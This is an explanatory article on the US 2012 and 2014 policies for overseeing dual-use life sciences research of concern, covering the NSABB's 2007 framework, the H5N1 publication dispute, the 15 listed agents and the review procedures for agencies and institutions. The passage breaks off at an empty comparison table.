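# The US Policies of 2012 and 2014 on Dual-Use Research of Concern

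## How the advisory board defined research of concern, 2001 to 2011

The United States government issued two policies, in March 2012 and September 2014, on life sciences research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. The first required federal agencies to review the research they fund or conduct, and the second required universities and other research institutions to review their own. Both covered only work that involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could produce one of seven kinds of effect. The government issued replacement policies in 2024 and July 2026.

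Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results people could use for good or for harm. A study of how a virus escapes the immune system, for example, may help someone design a vaccine or defeat one. Much of biology fits that description, so the policies aim at a much smaller part of it, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is work whose results someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. The concept and the seven categories come from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee of outside experts, which set them out in June 2007 in its *Proposed Framework for the Oversight of Dual Use Life Sciences Research* (the 2007 framework).

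### From the anthrax letters to an advisory board

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, letters containing anthrax began to appear in the US mail. They killed five people and sickened 17, and the FBI describes them as the worst biological attacks in the country's history. Officials were already worried about biological weapons. In 1992, President Yeltsin had acknowledged that the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned them. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) described the letters as speeding up these existing concerns.

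The Council is the working arm of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its committee, under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished the danger that someone might steal a dangerous microbe from a laboratory studying it from the danger that someone might use the results, knowledge or techniques of research to make a pathogen with new properties. Congress had already addressed theft in laws of 2001 and 2002, which made laboratories register their holdings of certain pathogens and toxins (the "select agents"), barred some people from possessing them, and provided for physical security. Guidelines on genetic engineering already protected laboratory workers and the surrounding environment from accidents. But the committee found that none of these rules addressed misuse of the knowledge itself. No national or international body had the authority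 to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before the work began.

Locks and protective suits do not prevent the misuse of published results, because people outside the laboratory can read the paper. The anthrax letters gave the policy debate its urgency, but the later DURC policies do not address that kind of attack, which required access to an existing pathogen rather than a new research finding.

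The committee named seven classes of "experiments of concern." These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen more transmissible;
- alter the range of hosts it infects;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

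Review would start with the institutional biosafety committees. About 400 of these had registered with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), mostly because their institutions received NIH money for work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. Hard cases would go to a national committee and possibly to the NIH director, who could refuse permission. The committee that proposed this review system left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also asked for a standing national board to advise on the whole system.

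The Department of Health and Human Services created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004. In *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, a report for Congress, Shea (2007) counted twelve duties in the board's charter. The first was to develop criteria for identifying dual-use research. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members from biology, law, security and related fields, none of them federal employees. Agencies that fund or conduct life sciences research send non-voting representatives. The board first met on June 30, 2005.

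The NSABB has no power to regulate. According to NIH, which supplies its staff, the board does not approve experiments, though the health secretary may ask for its view of a particular experiment or manuscript. One such request came within months, when *Science* was about to publish the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse, and they recommended that an editorial on biosecurity accompany the article. The board had not yet agreed on a definition of research of concern. It approved draft criteria in July 2006, along with principles for communicating research and material for a code of conduct, and then combined all three into a single proposal for oversight.

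### The criterion of 2007

Dennis Kasper, the Harvard physician who chaired the board, presented the draft framework in April 2007. According to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2007), its premise was that virtually all life sciences research has dual-use potential but very little of it is of concern. At the February 2008 meeting, board member Stuart Levy complained that the minutes of the earlier discussion blurred this distinction, and the NSABB's *Minutes of Meeting* (2008) record a promise to add a clarifying note.

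A single criterion separated research of concern from the larger class of dual-use research. Reviewers were to ask, "based on current understanding," what knowledge, products or technologies a project could be "reasonably anticipated" to yield. The project was of concern if any of these "could be directly misapplied by others" in a way that posed a threat to public health and safety, plants (including crops), animals, the environment or materiel (equipment and supplies). The 2012 policy added the word "significant" before "threat."

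Each of the three phrases narrows the definition. The questions for reviewers in the NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of tools excerpted from the framework, help show how.

"Current understanding" means that reviewers judge research by what scientists know at the time. They do not have to imagine every use that a future discovery might make possible. Because their judgment can go out of date and experiments produce unexpected results, the board wanted scientists to reassess their work periodically instead of clearing it once at the start.

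The phrase "reasonably anticipated" refers to likelihood. Before deciding whether research met this criterion, reviewers were to ask how many people, animals or plants a misuse might affect, whether countermeasures existed, how much skill and equipment a malicious user would need, and whether the danger was in the near or distant future. If they could see no potential threat, the analysis ended.

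"Directly misapplied" is the least obvious of the three. The board told reviewers to ask whether a malicious user would have to combine the finding with other information or technology, and if so, whether that was already available. A finding that was not dangerous on its own could therefore meet the test if everything else needed to misuse it was available. It would presumably fail if it would become dangerous only after several further discoveries.

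The board admitted that it could not quantify the risk of misuse, but one of its principles was that the degree of oversight should match the likelihood and possible consequences of misuse. In practice, informed people had to work through the same questions and judge how much oversight was appropriate.

### The seven categories

To help those people, the board described seven categories of research that deserved especially careful assessment. They cover work that could:

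1. **Enhance the harmful consequences of an agent or toxin.** A more virulent microbe would cause more illness and death in an attack of the same size.
2. **Disrupt immunity, or the effectiveness of an immunization, without clinical or agricultural justification.** Vaccination often protects a whole population, and a method of defeating it would remove that protection at a stroke. The qualification spares ordinary medicine, which sometimes suppresses immunity on purpose, as in transplant patients.
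3. **Confer resistance to useful preventive or therapeutic measures, or help an agent evade detection.** Doctors and veterinarians contain outbreaks with drugs and diagnostic tests. The loss of either costs time and lives.
4. **Increase an agent's stability, transmissibility or capacity for dissemination.** Many pathogens survive poorly outside a host or pass poorly between hosts, which limits the harm they can do.
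5. **Alter the host range or tropism of an agent.** Tropism is an agent's preference for particular tissues. A species that has never met a pathogen is likely to have little immunity to it.
6. **Enhance the susceptibility of a host population.** Here the change is in the people, animals or crops, so a reviewer who looks only at the microbe would miss it.
7. **Generate a novel pathogenic agent or toxin, or reconstitute an eradicated or extinct one.** Immunity and stocks of medicine may both be lacking, and guarding existing samples is no help against someone who can build the agent anew.

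The board's list is clearly based on the 2004 list, with some changes. The board merged drug resistance with evasion of detection and dropped weaponization as a separate category, although the fourth category includes stabilizing an agent, which the Fink committee had given as an example of weaponization. The sixth category, host susceptibility, was new. The committee had dealt only with microbial threats and had expected the list to grow.

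Research that fell into one of the board's categories was not automatically DURC. Suppose two laboratories each make a microbe more harmful. One confirms a well-known effect in a strain that doctors can easily treat. The other finds a new mechanism that also works in common organisms and for which no countermeasure exists. Both projects belong in the first category, but on the board's questions only the second looks like a serious candidate for DURC. Even a serious risk did not automatically rule out publication. The board had supported publishing the work that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, a clear case of bringing back an extinct agent.

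Research outside all seven categories could still be of concern, because the categories were only an aid to applying the criterion. Kasper's working group accepted that it could not foresee every situation in a guidance document.

The framework also contained no list of agents. NIH likewise explained, in describing the board's work, that research may be dual-use whether or not it involves select agents. Shea had described institutions that identified dual-use research by the pathogens involved, often using the select agent list, and experts who preferred general criteria. Shea added that the two approaches might be combined. Of these known options, the board chose criteria alone. A list is easy to apply but doesn't cover an experiment that makes an unlisted microbe dangerous, whereas criteria can, provided that somebody recognizes the experiment.

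### Who would apply it

The principal investigator (PI), the scientist responsible for the project, would assess its dual-use potential. Kasper's working group called researchers the most critical element of the system because it considered them best placed to foresee what their work might produce. It proposed a check box on grant applications where the PI would confirm having considered the project's dual-use potential and say whether there was any. At least once a year, the PI would also assure the institution that this assessment was continuing.

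In most cases the institution could rely on the PI's answer. Only projects that the PI flagged as possible DURC would go to a local committee with the right expertise. The board suggested using an existing biosafety committee with extra members, since many of the relevant experiments involved recombinant DNA and would come before it anyway, but an institution could set up a separate body instead. (The 2014 policy made a committee of this general kind compulsory under the name "institutional review entity.") The committee would weigh risks against benefits. It could then monitor the work, ask for a change such as a different strain of the organism, or help plan how and when the scientists would communicate their results. Stopping an experiment was also possible, though the board thought this might need discussion at a higher level. The board held that restricting publication "should be the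 rare exception rather than the rule."

The board's 2007 proposal called for lighter review than the Fink committee had proposed in 2004. The Fink proposal would have had a biosafety committee review every experiment in the seven classes, with a national body above it that could reject experiments. Under the board's proposal, the scientist's own judgment would settle most cases.

The board also preferred federal guidelines to regulation, following the precedent set for recombinant DNA research. Biologists had raised concerns about gene splicing in the 1970s, and the oversight system that followed relied on NIH guidelines, local committees and funding conditions. Kasper's group studied this system alongside those for research on human subjects and animals. Agencies can amend guidelines as the science changes, and they can also enforce them. The group recommended making compliance a condition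 of funding, with penalties for those who failed to comply. Funding conditions do not apply to companies or private laboratories that take no federal money. A separate NSABB group, working on synthetic biology, said in preliminary recommendations in 2008 that oversight should extend beyond federally funded research.

### The objections of 2008

On July 15, 2008, the Association of American Universities (2008) and five other university and scientific associations criticized the comparison with recombinant DNA in a joint letter to Kasper. They praised the principles on communication and accepted that researchers have a responsibility to be aware of misuse. Their main objection was to the trigger for review. It is clear whether a project uses recombinant DNA, human subjects or animals, but deciding whether a project needs review as dual-use research is a matter of interpretation. The associations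 expected some scientists to report far too much and others far too little, neither of which would improve security.

They had evidence from surveys of their own members, which showed high awareness of dual-use issues among scientists close to the subject, such as those working with select agents, and much lower awareness among others. This exposed a weakness in the PI-first design. A criterion without a list of agents is most valuable for catching unexpected experiments in ordinary laboratories, where the fewest scientists knew what to look for. The board had made education a pillar of the framework to address this, but that work had barely begun. Anne Vidaver, a member, told the February 2008 meeting that awareness was low among an audience at Texas A&M's agriculture school. Barry Erlick, another member, said that many conversations with scientists had been confrontational, with questions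 such as "What are you going to do to us?!"

The associations also objected that the draft recommended sanctions for noncompliance without explaining what would count as compliance. They said it left liability unclear, which might lead institutions to drop valuable research to be safe. They added that it could appear to support controls on information deemed sensitive only after the fact, although long-standing US policy allowed the results of federally funded fundamental research to be restricted only through formal classification. They asked the government to go through the federal rulemaking process before putting any of the framework into effect.

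On the day of the letter, the government held a public consultation at NIH. *U.S. Government Public Consultation Meeting on the NSABB's Proposed Oversight Framework*, a summary by Mazanec, a health department official, reports that speakers similarly wanted greater specificity. They found lists more concrete and suggested several, including the select agent list and the seven experiments of 2004. They also thought the board was wise to limit itself to research "of concern." They disagreed on whether requirements should take the form of guidance, a condition of award or regulation. The organizers had asked what share of research at each institution the criterion would capture, but the summary gives no figure.

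### The framework inside the government

By the time of the consultation, the framework had been moving through the government for about a year. The health department reviewed it and sent it to the White House, which had passed it to other departments by February 2008. Kenneth Staley, who directed biodefense policy at the White House Homeland Security Council, told the board at the time that its recommendations might move a little faster than earlier ones. At the same meeting, the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, later one of the six signatories, worried that policy was going ahead without enough outside input.

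Work on federal guidelines moved slowly. In December 2009, two and a half years after the board had recommended them, a new administration was still planning an outline. In *USG Policy Actions on Biosecurity*, a presentation from the White House science office, DiEuliis (2009) told the board that an interagency working group was to analyze the framework, find gaps and overlaps, identify policy options and produce the outline.

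The government had acted on some of the board's other recommendations. NIH's examples include guidance for companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA, clearer select agent rules and revised guidelines on synthetic nucleic acids. These measures all concern synthetic DNA or particular agents, and none sets up oversight of DURC. NIH told biosafety committees that they were not required to take on that oversight, although their institutions could assign it to them. Until March 2012, no government-wide policy required a federal agency or a university to look for DURC.

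## The March 2012 policy for federal agencies

The US government released the policy on March 29, 2012. That day, the NSABB was meeting in closed session to advise for the second time on whether journals should publish two papers about avian influenza. The dispute over those papers explains much of the policy's timing, but most of the policy's wording comes from the 2007 framework.

### The dispute over two influenza papers

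The H5N1 strain of avian influenza circulates in birds and occasionally infects people, almost always after direct contact with a sick bird. In written testimony to the Senate titled *Dual Use Research of Concern*, Fauci (2012) reported about 600 confirmed human cases since 2003, nearly 60 percent of them fatal. The virus spread poorly from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread among mammals.

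The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that Anthony Fauci directed, had funded two teams to study the question. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Both produced modified viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. After the teams had done the experiments, NIAID staff learned of the results, recognized possible DURC, and referred the manuscripts to the NIH office that manages the NSABB.

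The board's first advice became public on December 20, 2011. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let a malicious reader repeat the work. The health department agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that board members called the recommendation a first. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, later told an April 26, 2012 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012), that the members unanimously opposed publishing the papers as they stood but split over the recommendation to allow redacted versions.

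Health officials who track influenza had a legitimate use for the details that redaction would remove. The journals would consider cuts only if the government found a way to get the full papers to such people. NIH said in December that the government was working on a system for this, and the board was still calling for one in March. On January 20, leading H5N1 researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. The pause lasted longer than 60 days, and in late April Fauci favored extending it further.

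In February both scientists presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva. Fouchier also clarified that the modified virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. The meeting's participants preferred delaying the full papers to publishing redacted versions quickly. The authors then revised their manuscripts, and the government asked the NSABB to review them again.

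This time the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasoning. The majority did not think the revised papers would enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They thought the data might help officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and they feared that withholding it would damage international cooperation on influenza. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper still "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that it would be of much use to existing surveillance soon.

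Some of the evidence behind the reversal was secret. Keim told the senators that a classified briefing had given many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably raise the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. The members could not examine the underlying evidence and had to largely trust the assessment.

Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, one of the six dissenters, accused NIH officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to bring about the reversal. *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own center publishes, reported the accusation and NIH's reply that it had sought the most rigorous scientific review possible. Keim conceded that the main speakers were the investigators themselves, who wanted their work published, but he thought the board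 had allowed for this by questioning Fouchier for more than two hours. Keim's answer does not apply to the intelligence briefing, which the members had no way to test.

The Scientist reported that Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius and NIH Director Francis Collins accepted the new advice on April 20. Kawaoka's paper appeared online on May 2.

### How far the dispute caused the policy

The government had been working toward a policy since the NSABB delivered its 2007 framework, which supplied the definition and the categories. In a December 2011 statement, NIH said the government was already developing an oversight policy. Daniel Gerstein, a senior science official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate committee that the new policy reflected much of what the department already did to comply with the treaty banning biological weapons, including screening its projects against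 the NSABB's seven categories. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also already reviewed studies by their own staff, according to CIDRAP News' *US debuts life sciences dual-use research policy* (2012).

There is equally direct evidence that the dispute hastened the work. The NSABB attributed the policy partly to "the urgency of the recent deliberations." Fauci testified that public concern had led the government to re-examine how it handled DURC, and that this resulted in a formal government-wide policy. Pressure also came from Congress, where Representative Jim Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin had asked the White House science adviser to explain, by March 31, why the NSABB had considered the dangers only after the studies were complete. The policy appeared two days before that deadline.

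The dispute therefore seems to explain the policy's timing, after nearly five years of slow progress, but not its contents. The policy also affected the dispute. Keim named it as one reason the board shifted its position on the papers, since members could now expect the government to examine such work earlier.

Reviewers applying the policy would probably have identified the two studies, because both involved a listed virus and increased its transmissibility. Still, the Associated Press (2012) reported that regular review probably would not have prevented the argument over the results, though it might have given officials some warning. The policy also did not settle which influenza experiments scientists should do at all. The NSABB asked for separate guidance on certain "gain-of-function" studies, meaning research that gives an organism new or enhanced properties.

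### The three-part test

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* is four pages long. In a talk to a group representing research universities, Patterson (2012), in *Dual Use Research of Concern*, described its scope as a test in three steps. Amy Patterson was NIH's associate director for science policy. A project is DURC under the policy only if it passes all three:

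1. It involves at least one of the 15 listed agents.
2. It produces, aims to produce, or can reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects.
3. It meets the definition of DURC.

A project that tests an existing antibiotic against plague bacteria, for example, passes the first step and normally fails the second. A project likely to make the bacteria resistant to a useful drug passes both, and reviewers must then decide whether it also meets the definition of DURC. At the second step, an effect counts once it occurs or becomes foreseeable, even if the scientist did not intend it.

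The 15 listed agents are:

- **Eight viruses:** highly pathogenic avian influenza virus, Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus, Marburg virus, reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, rinderpest virus (which causes cattle plague), and variola major and variola minor viruses (which cause smallpox).
- **Six bacteria:** *Bacillus anthracis* (anthrax), *Burkholderia mallei* (glanders), *Burkholderia pseudomallei* (melioidosis), *Francisella tularensis* (tularemia), *Yersinia pestis* (plague), and toxin-producing strains of *Clostridium botulinum* (botulism).
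- **One toxin:** botulinum neurotoxin.

The U.S. government chose the 15 agents as those that "pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse" and have the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest, which affect livestock, are presumably on the list because of the economic criterion. All 15 were already select agents, so laboratories holding them were familiar with federal oversight.

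Patterson presented the short list as a starting point, since the policy's scope might need adjusting once agencies had used it and assessed its effects. Critics later argued that the list was too narrow.

The list partly met the universities' 2008 objection that the trigger for review was unclear, since anyone can check whether a laboratory works with Ebola virus. The later steps still depend on judgment. In a second talk a week after the first, Patterson (2012) told the NIH director's advisory committee that identifying DURC was still more of a judgment call than other kinds of research review. Patterson added that scientists are not traditionally trained to assess how others might misuse their work.

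### What changed from the 2007 framework

According to a footnote, the policy's definition of DURC is a modified version of the NSABB's. The most important change is to the description of harm. The board's definition covered research that others could directly misapply "to pose a threat," while the policy's requires "a significant threat with broad potential consequences." In 2007, the scale of the potential harm was only one of several questions for reviewers. The 2012 wording made it part of the definition, so a finding that could help someone poison one person would not qualify.

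Other edits widened the definition slightly. The policy added "information" to the possible products of research and "national security" to the things under threat. It also dropped the words "by others," so the definition no longer implies that only someone other than the researcher could misuse the research.

The list of agents made a much larger difference. In 2007 the seven categories were only an aid to judgment and applied to any agent. In 2012 a project had to fall into one of the categories to be covered by the policy, and the government reworded each category to refer to the listed agents.

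| Category | 2007 framework | 2012 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful consequences | Enhances those of any agent or toxin | Enhances those of a listed agent |
| 2. Immunity | Disrupts immunity or an immunization without clinical or agricultural justification | The same, but only for protection against a listed agent |
| 3. Resistance and detection | Helps any agent or toxin resist useful treatments or escape detection | Helps a listed agent do so |
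| 4. Stability and spread | Increases the stability, transmissibility or dissemination of any agent or toxin | Increases those of a listed agent |
| 5. Host range and tropism | Alters those of any agent or toxin | Alters those of a listed agent |
| 6. Host susceptibility | Makes a host population more susceptible | Makes it more susceptible to a listed agent |
| 7. New and extinct agents | Generates a novel agent or toxin, or reconstitutes an eradicated or extinct one | Generates or reconstitutes an eradicated or extinct agent that is on the list |

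The seventh category no longer included novel agents. It kept the verb "generates" from 2007 but applied it only to eradicated or extinct agents. Novel agents were dropped because the policy relied on a list, and nobody can list a pathogen that does not yet exist. Altering a listed virus so much that it was effectively new might still come under another category, such as the one on transmissibility, but the policy did not cover building a dangerous microbe without using any listed agent.

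The requirement that an extinct agent be on the list narrowed the category further, to little more than smallpox, rinderpest and the 1918 influenza virus. Recreating an extinct pathogen not on the list would fall outside the policy, however dangerous the result.

The 2012 wording also made the sixth category, on host susceptibility, much narrower. A study that left a crop more vulnerable to an unlisted fungus no longer counted. The definition of DURC still mentions threats to crops, although none of the 15 listed agents is primarily a plant pathogen.

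### What agencies had to do

The 2012 policy made the agency paying for the research responsible for noticing problems, a task the 2007 framework had left to the principal investigator. Each federal agency that conducted or funded life sciences research was to inventory its current and proposed projects, both those of its own scientists ("intramural") and those it funded elsewhere ("extramural"). It would check initial proposals and any progress reports against the list and the seven categories, then decide which of the matching projects were DURC.

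The agency had to assess the risks and benefits of each DURC project, including any risks from the research methods themselves or from open access to the results. It then had to draw up a risk mitigation plan with the scientist or institution. A plan could change the design of the experiment, strengthen laboratory safety or security, or specify when and how the scientists would communicate their results. It could also call for tests of whether existing drugs or vaccines worked against the products of the research. If they did, the scientists were to say so in their publications.

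If an agency identified dual-use research of concern before funding began, it could write risk-mitigation measures into the terms of the grant or contract. If the work was already under way, the agency was to consider changing those terms. When that was impossible or undesirable, it could only ask the institution to adopt the measures voluntarily.

If a plan could not reduce the risk enough, the agency had three last resorts:

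- **Voluntary redaction.** The agency could ask the authors to remove material from a publication, as the government had done with the H5N1 papers.
- **Classification.** The agency could make the research secret, within its existing legal authority. It could also consider referring the work to another agency for funding.
- **Funding.** The agency could refuse the money or cut it off.

None of these allowed an agency to order a scientist to withhold an unclassified paper, in keeping with the long-standing rule on classification. A footnote warned that restricting publication might have implications under export control law. This was a current concern because the Dutch government was then considering export controls on Fouchier's paper.

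Agencies also had to report to the president's adviser on homeland security and counterterrorism. Within 60 days, by May 28, 2012, they were to report how many projects involved a listed agent and how many of those also fell into one of the seven categories. Within 90 days, by June 27, they were to report the number of DURC projects, broken down by agent and category, and summarize the risks and the measures to address them. They also had to count current projects identified through initial proposals separately from those identified through progress reports, which would show how often concerns emerged only after work had started. Further reports were due "biannually."

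One of the policy's two stated purposes was collecting information for a later, improved version, which helps explain the emphasis on counting. The language was mild for a government directive: agencies "should" carry out the reviews and "are requested" to submit the reports. NIH (2013) issued a notice to put the policy into effect on August 28, 2013, 17 months after the policy's release.

The inventory covered only unclassified projects, and the policy did not apply to research without federal funding. Gerstein warned that much DURC was not under direct US government control. Keim argued that funding agencies and the scientists they support have inherent conflicts of interest, and wanted independent "external eyes" on how agencies carried out the policy. The policy allowed the government to consult the NSABB but did not require it to submit any project to the board.

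### The first reviews

NIH had completed its own review by the time the policy came out. Fauci said then that it had found fewer than 10 projects needing further risk management. At the Senate hearing four weeks later, Fauci gave more exact figures for NIAID, which supports most of NIH's research on dangerous pathogens:

| What NIAID reviewed | Number | Found to be DURC |
|---|---|---|
| Intramural projects | 404 | 0 |
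| Intramural manuscripts | 147 | 0 |
| Extramural grants and contracts | 381 | 10 |

Seven of the 10 extramural projects were on influenza, and there was one each on anthrax, plague and botulism. The 10 projects made up 2.6 percent of the extramural total and, excluding manuscripts, 1.3 percent of all 785 projects.

Other agencies' results are less clear. Gerstein told the senators that Homeland Security reviewed about 225 experiments a year and put 5 to 10 of them in its highest category of concern. These figures came from the department's older system, which also considered compliance with arms control treaties, so they are not comparable with NIAID's. Fauci assumed that the Defense Department funded some DURC, probably very little, but gave no number. In September 2014, Medical Xpress (2014) reported that, according to Patterson, a recent government check of a few hundred projects involving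 the 15 agents had found a handful that met the criteria.

The low counts fit the NSABB's original premise that very little research is of concern. They also suggest the burden on most scientists would be small. But they cannot show how much worrying research the government was funding overall, because the policy had reviewers look for DURC only in research involving the 15 agents.

The totals also do not show how reviewers reached their decisions. Thomas Inglesby, who directed the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and had opposed publication of Fouchier's paper, supported the policy but asked the government to share anonymous accounts of the 10 cases so that scientists could learn what had caused concern and how officials had reduced the risks. The policy required agencies to report to the White House, but it did not require them to publish anything.

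## The September 2014 policy for research institutions

The 2012 policy relied on officials who usually knew a project only from its proposal and progress reports. In a second policy, released on September 24, 2014, the government told universities and other research institutions to review their own work and gave them a year to prepare. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) reasoned in its *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) that institutions know the research in their own laboratories best. NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014), a set of answers to common questions, adds that investigators are often best placed to see what their results might make possible. Agencies continued their own reviews under the 2012 policy.

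The White House's announcement, *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise*, mentioned a recent series of incidents at US laboratories. The incidents did not cause the policy. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) points out that the government had published a draft in 2013, before the incidents.

### Whom the policy bound

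*United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) applied to a US institution if it received federal money for any life sciences research and conducted or sponsored research with a listed agent. The institution then had to review all its work with listed agents, whoever paid for it. For example, a university with a federal grant for diabetes research would have to review a plague study funded by a private foundation. A company with no federal life sciences money could run the same study without review, although the government "strongly encouraged" such companies to set up their own. The policy applied to foreign institutions only if they received US money for work on listed agents.

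The 2014 policy made compliance a condition of funding, as the NSABB's working group had recommended in 2007. The condition covered both the funded project and the institution's other work with listed agents.

The list of agents and the seven categories were the same as in 2012, but the government clarified what counted as work with a listed agent. According to OSTP, the policy exempted attenuated (weakened) strains only if the select agent program had already excluded them from its rules as attenuated, so a laboratory could not decide for itself that a strain was exempt.

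The 2014 policy covered any amount of botulinum neurotoxin, although the select agent rules exempt small quantities. It therefore applied to neuroscientists and clinical researchers who use the toxin as a tool or a medicine, such as Botox, and who might never have thought of their work as biosecurity research. At a workshop in July 2015, participants asked for an exemption because they did not expect such studies to produce any of the seven effects. According to NIH's *DURC Stakeholder Meeting Summary* (2015), the government answered that it would keep the rule for the time being and monitor the burden it imposed.

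### Who did what

Review began with the principal investigator (PI), who had to notify the institutional review entity (IRE), the committee that decided whether research was DURC, as soon as a project involved a listed agent. The PI also had to say whether the project might produce any of the seven effects, and to notify the IRE again if an effect later appeared or became foreseeable, or if the work began to look like DURC. Everyone in the laboratory who worked with a listed agent needed training on DURC.

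The IRE had at least five members. Between them, they needed enough expertise to judge the institution's research, along with knowledge of federal policy, biosafety and biosecurity. Members who were involved in a project or had a direct financial interest in it had to step aside, except to provide information. The committee confirmed that the project used a listed agent, checked the PI's assessment of the seven effects and, if at least one applied, carried out a risk assessment to decide whether the work was DURC. There were three possible outcomes:

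- **No listed effect.** The review ended, and the institution did not have to notify the government. The PI still had to watch for changes.
- **A listed effect, but not DURC.** The institution notified the funding agency within 30 days. The work could go ahead without waiting for the agency to agree.
- **DURC.** The institution notified the agency within 30 days, and the work had to wait until the agency approved a risk mitigation plan.

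Every project with a listed agent went to the committee, even if the PI saw no danger, so the committee had a larger role than in the 2007 framework. This reduced the risk that a problem would go unnoticed because the PI knew little about misuse, as long as the PI reported using the agent.

Each institution also named a contact for dual-use research, who answered questions about compliance and dealt with the funding agency. OSTP explained that this person did not need to know all the answers and could be an existing employee. The institution as a whole was responsible for compliance.

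The funding agency approved mitigation plans and could disagree with an IRE's decision that research was or was not DURC. It had to consult the institution before making a final determination. A PI who disputed a finding of DURC could appeal within the institution. The policy did not require institutions to offer a similar appeal to someone who thought the IRE had wrongly cleared a project.

### One project, from March to July

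Suppose a microbiologist at a US university has an NIH grant to study how the bacterium that causes melioidosis becomes resistant to an antibiotic that doctors rely on. The scientist tells the IRE that the project involves a listed agent and might make it resistant to a useful treatment, which is one of the seven effects. The committee agrees, assesses the risks, and decides on March 1 that the project is DURC. The latest permitted dates for the next steps are:

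| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | The university notifies NIH, naming the scientist, the agent and the expected effect, and explaining the decision | 30 days after the review |
| May 30 | The university sends NIH a draft risk mitigation plan | 90 days after the decision |
| June 29 | NIH gives its initial response | 30 days after receiving the draft |
| July 29 | NIH and the university settle the final plan | 60 days after receiving the draft |

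If the institution and the funding agency take all the time allowed, the work is on hold for 150 days. They can finish sooner, and under the policy institutions are to develop the plan with the PI and the agency, so the draft should not surprise NIH.

If a private foundation funded the study, the university would still notify NIH, which would refer the case to a suitable federal agency. If other universities took part through subawards, the university that received the grant directly would notify the agency and submit each institution's plan.

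The IRE must review the plan at least once a year. It might find that the project is no longer DURC, perhaps because doctors have adopted a better drug. The university must report such a change, or any revision of the plan, within 30 days, and the agency must approve revisions.

The university keeps its records of the review and the plan for the length of the grant plus three years, with a minimum of eight years unless the law requires a shorter period. For a four-year grant, the eight-year minimum would apply. The university keeps training records for the length of the grant plus three years, which would be seven years for the same grant.

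When institutions applied for federal funding, they certified that they complied with the policy, for instance by signing the first page of a grant application. They had 30 days to report any violation and explain how they would prevent another. An agency could suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other life sciences research at the institution, or deny future funding. Researchers in unrelated fields could therefore lose their grants because another laboratory at their institution had failed to report its work. NIH (2014) told its grantees that it would enforce the policy under its ordinary rules for grants.

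### What changed after the 2013 draft

OSTP published the draft on February 22, 2013, and invited comments for 60 days. It received 38 comments from 27 entities, including 20 comments from research institutions. Most of the resulting changes were procedural, and OSTP did not change the list of agents.

The largest change was to the PI's role. Under the 2013 draft, also titled *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences*, PIs would only have identified work with a listed agent and referred it to the committee. Nine of the 14 comments on this point favored having PIs assess the seven effects as well. Two institutions whose PIs already did this said it improved compliance and showed where scientists needed training. Four comments opposed it on the grounds that the judgment was subjective and PIs might lack the expertise. The final policy included the PI's assessment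 but left the decision to the IRE, which partly addresses that objection.

Institutions also did not want to review projects that might never receive funding. Eight of 13 comments said that scientists submit more proposals than agencies fund, so reviewing all of them would waste effort. OSTP removed the references to review before a grant application and instead required institutions to finish their review by the time the research began. The funding agency still had to make its own risk assessment of any DURC before deciding whether to fund it.

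Some institutions feared that one project could end up with two mitigation plans, one under each policy. The final text allowed a plan agreed under the 2012 policy to remain in effect. The IRE did not have to repeat the initial review, but it had to review the existing plan every year.

The comments made little difference to the choice of committee. Twelve of 19 favored using the existing biosafety committee, which would be less work than creating a new one. Four opposed this or asked for more information. Concerns included a lack of expertise and slower reviews of recombinant DNA work. The draft had let institutions use a biosafety committee, create a new committee or use an outside one, including a commercial service. The final policy kept these options and added the five-member minimum.

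OSTP made several smaller changes:

| Subject | 2013 draft | 2014 policy |
|---|---|---|
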